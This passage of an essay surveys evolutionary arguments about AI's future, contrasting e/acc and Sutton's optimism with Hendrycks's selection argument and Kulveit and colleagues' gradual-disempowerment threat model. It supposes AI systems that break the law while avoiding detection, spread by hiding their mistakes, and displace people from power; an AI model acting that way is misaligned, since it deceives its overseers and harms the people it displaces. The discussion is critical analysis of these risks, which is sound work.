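Even if the physics were right, people could not infer from it what they should want. One reader replied to the e/acc notes with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer, reasoning that the universe wants to recycle her nutrients. Bostrom makes a similar point with a plague that kills every mammal. The germ would have proved fitter, but that would not oblige anyone to call the outcome good.

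The e/acc notes answer the Mindless Outsourcers scenario directly. They dismiss the worry about "zombie" intelligence, meaning high intelligence without consciousness, because they hold that conscious minds would have an evolutionary advantage. A critic in *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* identifies this claim as a central point of disagreement. The notes assume that consciousness appears once intelligence reaches a certain scale, which nobody has shown. A customer who pays for a correct answer has no obvious reason to care whether the system that produced it was conscious. Even if consciousness always came with intelligence, Bostrom's second scenario would still be possible, because the overworked minds in it are conscious.

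Sutton reaches a similar attitude without appealing to thermodynamics. In *The future of AI*, he suggests that people can see AI as "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and should then embrace it with courage and pride. He told Patel in 2025 that people can choose whether to regard AI systems as their offspring or be horrified by them, and that any change should be voluntary. Patel answered that kinship alone should not make people comfortable handing over power, since the Nazis were human too.

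Sutton's claim that the handover to AI is inevitable also does little to support his case for welcoming it, since he accepts that it could go well or badly. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, also disputes the inevitability, because it does not accept that people will always be unable to coordinate.

### Selection as a reason for pessimism

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, quotes Schmidhuber, who took comfort in belonging to a scheme that is "leading the universe from lower complexity towards higher complexity". Hendrycks replies that thinkers like him seem to confuse evolution with progress and goodness.

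Hendrycks uses evolution to predict a bad outcome. The biologist Richard Lewontin identified three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. None of these requires genes, and Hendrycks expects AI to meet all three, because companies run many different systems, build new ones from old ones and copy whatever succeeds. Suppose one firm tells its system never to break the law, and a rival tells its system never to get caught. The rival's system has all the first one's options and a few more, so it will tend to do better, and other firms will copy it. Hendrycks calls such behaviour selfish if it helps a system spread at others' expense, whether or not the system intends anything. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males, though they don't understand inheritance.

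Hendrycks thinks unchecked evolution would be bad for the AI systems as well. Arms races between species waste resources, cause suffering and often leave neither side better off. He adds that even people who dream of settling the universe would lose little by slowing down. They would give up at most a few galaxies a year, whereas they could lose everything in a disaster caused by haste.

Boudry and Friederich's reply that developers select AI systems much as breeders select dogs weakens this prediction but does not refute it. In Hendrycks's example, managers do the selecting, and they may choose a system that breaks the law without knowing it. If courts or customers usually found out, that system would stop being the better buy, so the prediction depends on how well people can detect what AI systems do.

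Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control even if no AI system set out to take it. Economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy but more importantly, in their view, because these institutions can't function without human work and thought. Pay for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent of the American economy for over a century, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. If AI did the work more cheaply, wages would shrink, and so would the influence of ordinary buyers. A state that taxed AI profits instead of wages would have less reason to represent its citizens, and AI companies could use those profits to shape its laws. Firms that kept people in charge would lose business to firms that did not.

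If this is right, it undermines Wright's best argument. Cooperation has widened because people needed one another, and it might stop benefiting people once nobody needed their work. Economists would reply that two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at producing everything. But the gain can be very small, and AI systems could still bid up the price of land and energy beyond what people can afford. States that live on oil revenue are a partial test of the argument about taxes. Many are autocracies, as Kulveit and colleagues would expect, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one, so good institutions can sometimes outlast the need that supported them.

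People might also lose influence while growing richer, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Suppose that people start with 99 per cent of all wealth and AI systems with 1 per cent, and that people's wealth grows by 2 per cent a year and the AI systems' by 4 per cent. After about 240 years, the AI systems own more than people do. After 500 years, people have nearly 20,000 times as much as they started with but own about 0.6 per cent of the total. Bostrom regards even a peaceful outcome of this kind as a disaster, because of everything that people could have done with the rest.

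### What optimists and pessimists share

Wright points out that the most fervent accelerationists and the most fervent "doomers", who expect AI to end in catastrophe, both believe that AI will soon start to improve itself very quickly. They also tend to agree that competition will decide which systems spread and that anyone who holds back will lose out. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Where is this all heading?* takes the danger of AI seriously "not in spite of, but because of my philosophical affinity for Effective Accelerationism". Accounts of gradual disempowerment also assume uninterrupted progress in AI, according to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). If a treaty or a chip shortage halted that progress, both the hopeful and the gloomy forecasts would fail.

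Hendrycks and the e/acc notes even cite the same theorem. The statistician Ronald Fisher showed that selection raises average fitness faster when fitness varies more. Fitness here means only the number of copies that each copy leaves. Suppose three AI systems are equally common, and each copy in use now leaves one, two or three copies next year, depending on the system. The average is 2. Next year the three systems make up a sixth, a third and a half of all copies, so the average rises to about 2.33. If every system had left two copies, the average would have stayed at 2. The e/acc notes conclude that societies should protect variety. But the calculation is the same whether the third system spreads because it is the most useful or because it is the best at hiding its mistakes, so the theorem can't settle whether the systems that spread will be good for anyone.

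The two sides also disagree about control. The e/acc notes argue that governments understand society too crudely to steer it, and that regulation suppresses the variety that lets society adapt. This is a fair warning about a singleton, which would have no rival to expose its errors. But if the effects of regulation are unpredictable, nobody can be confident that society will do well without it.

### Extinction under a rising maximum

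Palaeontologists usually estimate that more than 99 per cent of the species that ever lived have died out, yet the maximum complexity of life rose. Even a strong drive towards complexity is compatible with that much extinction. Suppose ten species exist at any time. In each era the nine simplest die out, and the survivor gives rise to nine new species, the most complex of which is one unit more complex than its parent. After 200 eras the maximum has risen by 200 units, and 1,800 of the 1,810 species that ever lived are extinct.

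A rising maximum therefore doesn't mean that the species currently holding the record will survive. Trilobites and sabre-toothed cats are both on Gould's list of record-holders, and both are extinct. Wright's thought experiment, in which clever animals keep re-evolving after an alien wipes them out, is reassuring about the future of cleverness but not about the fate of the animals she killed. If AI replaced people, the trend Wright describes could continue without them. The e/acc notes argue that we would not exist if every ancestral species had feared its successors. That may be true, but it gives only the successors a reason to be glad.

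The history of life gives pessimists less support than they might expect. If a typical species lasts a million years, its chance of dying out in any one century is about 1 in 10,000, so the extinction record by itself gives little reason to expect trouble soon. Simpler species can also survive as maximum complexity rises, as bacteria have. But gorillas have fared much worse since people appeared, largely because people clear the forests they live in, and Hendrycks notes that their survival now depends entirely on people. Kulveit and colleagues think AI systems might outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, which would put people in the gorillas' position.
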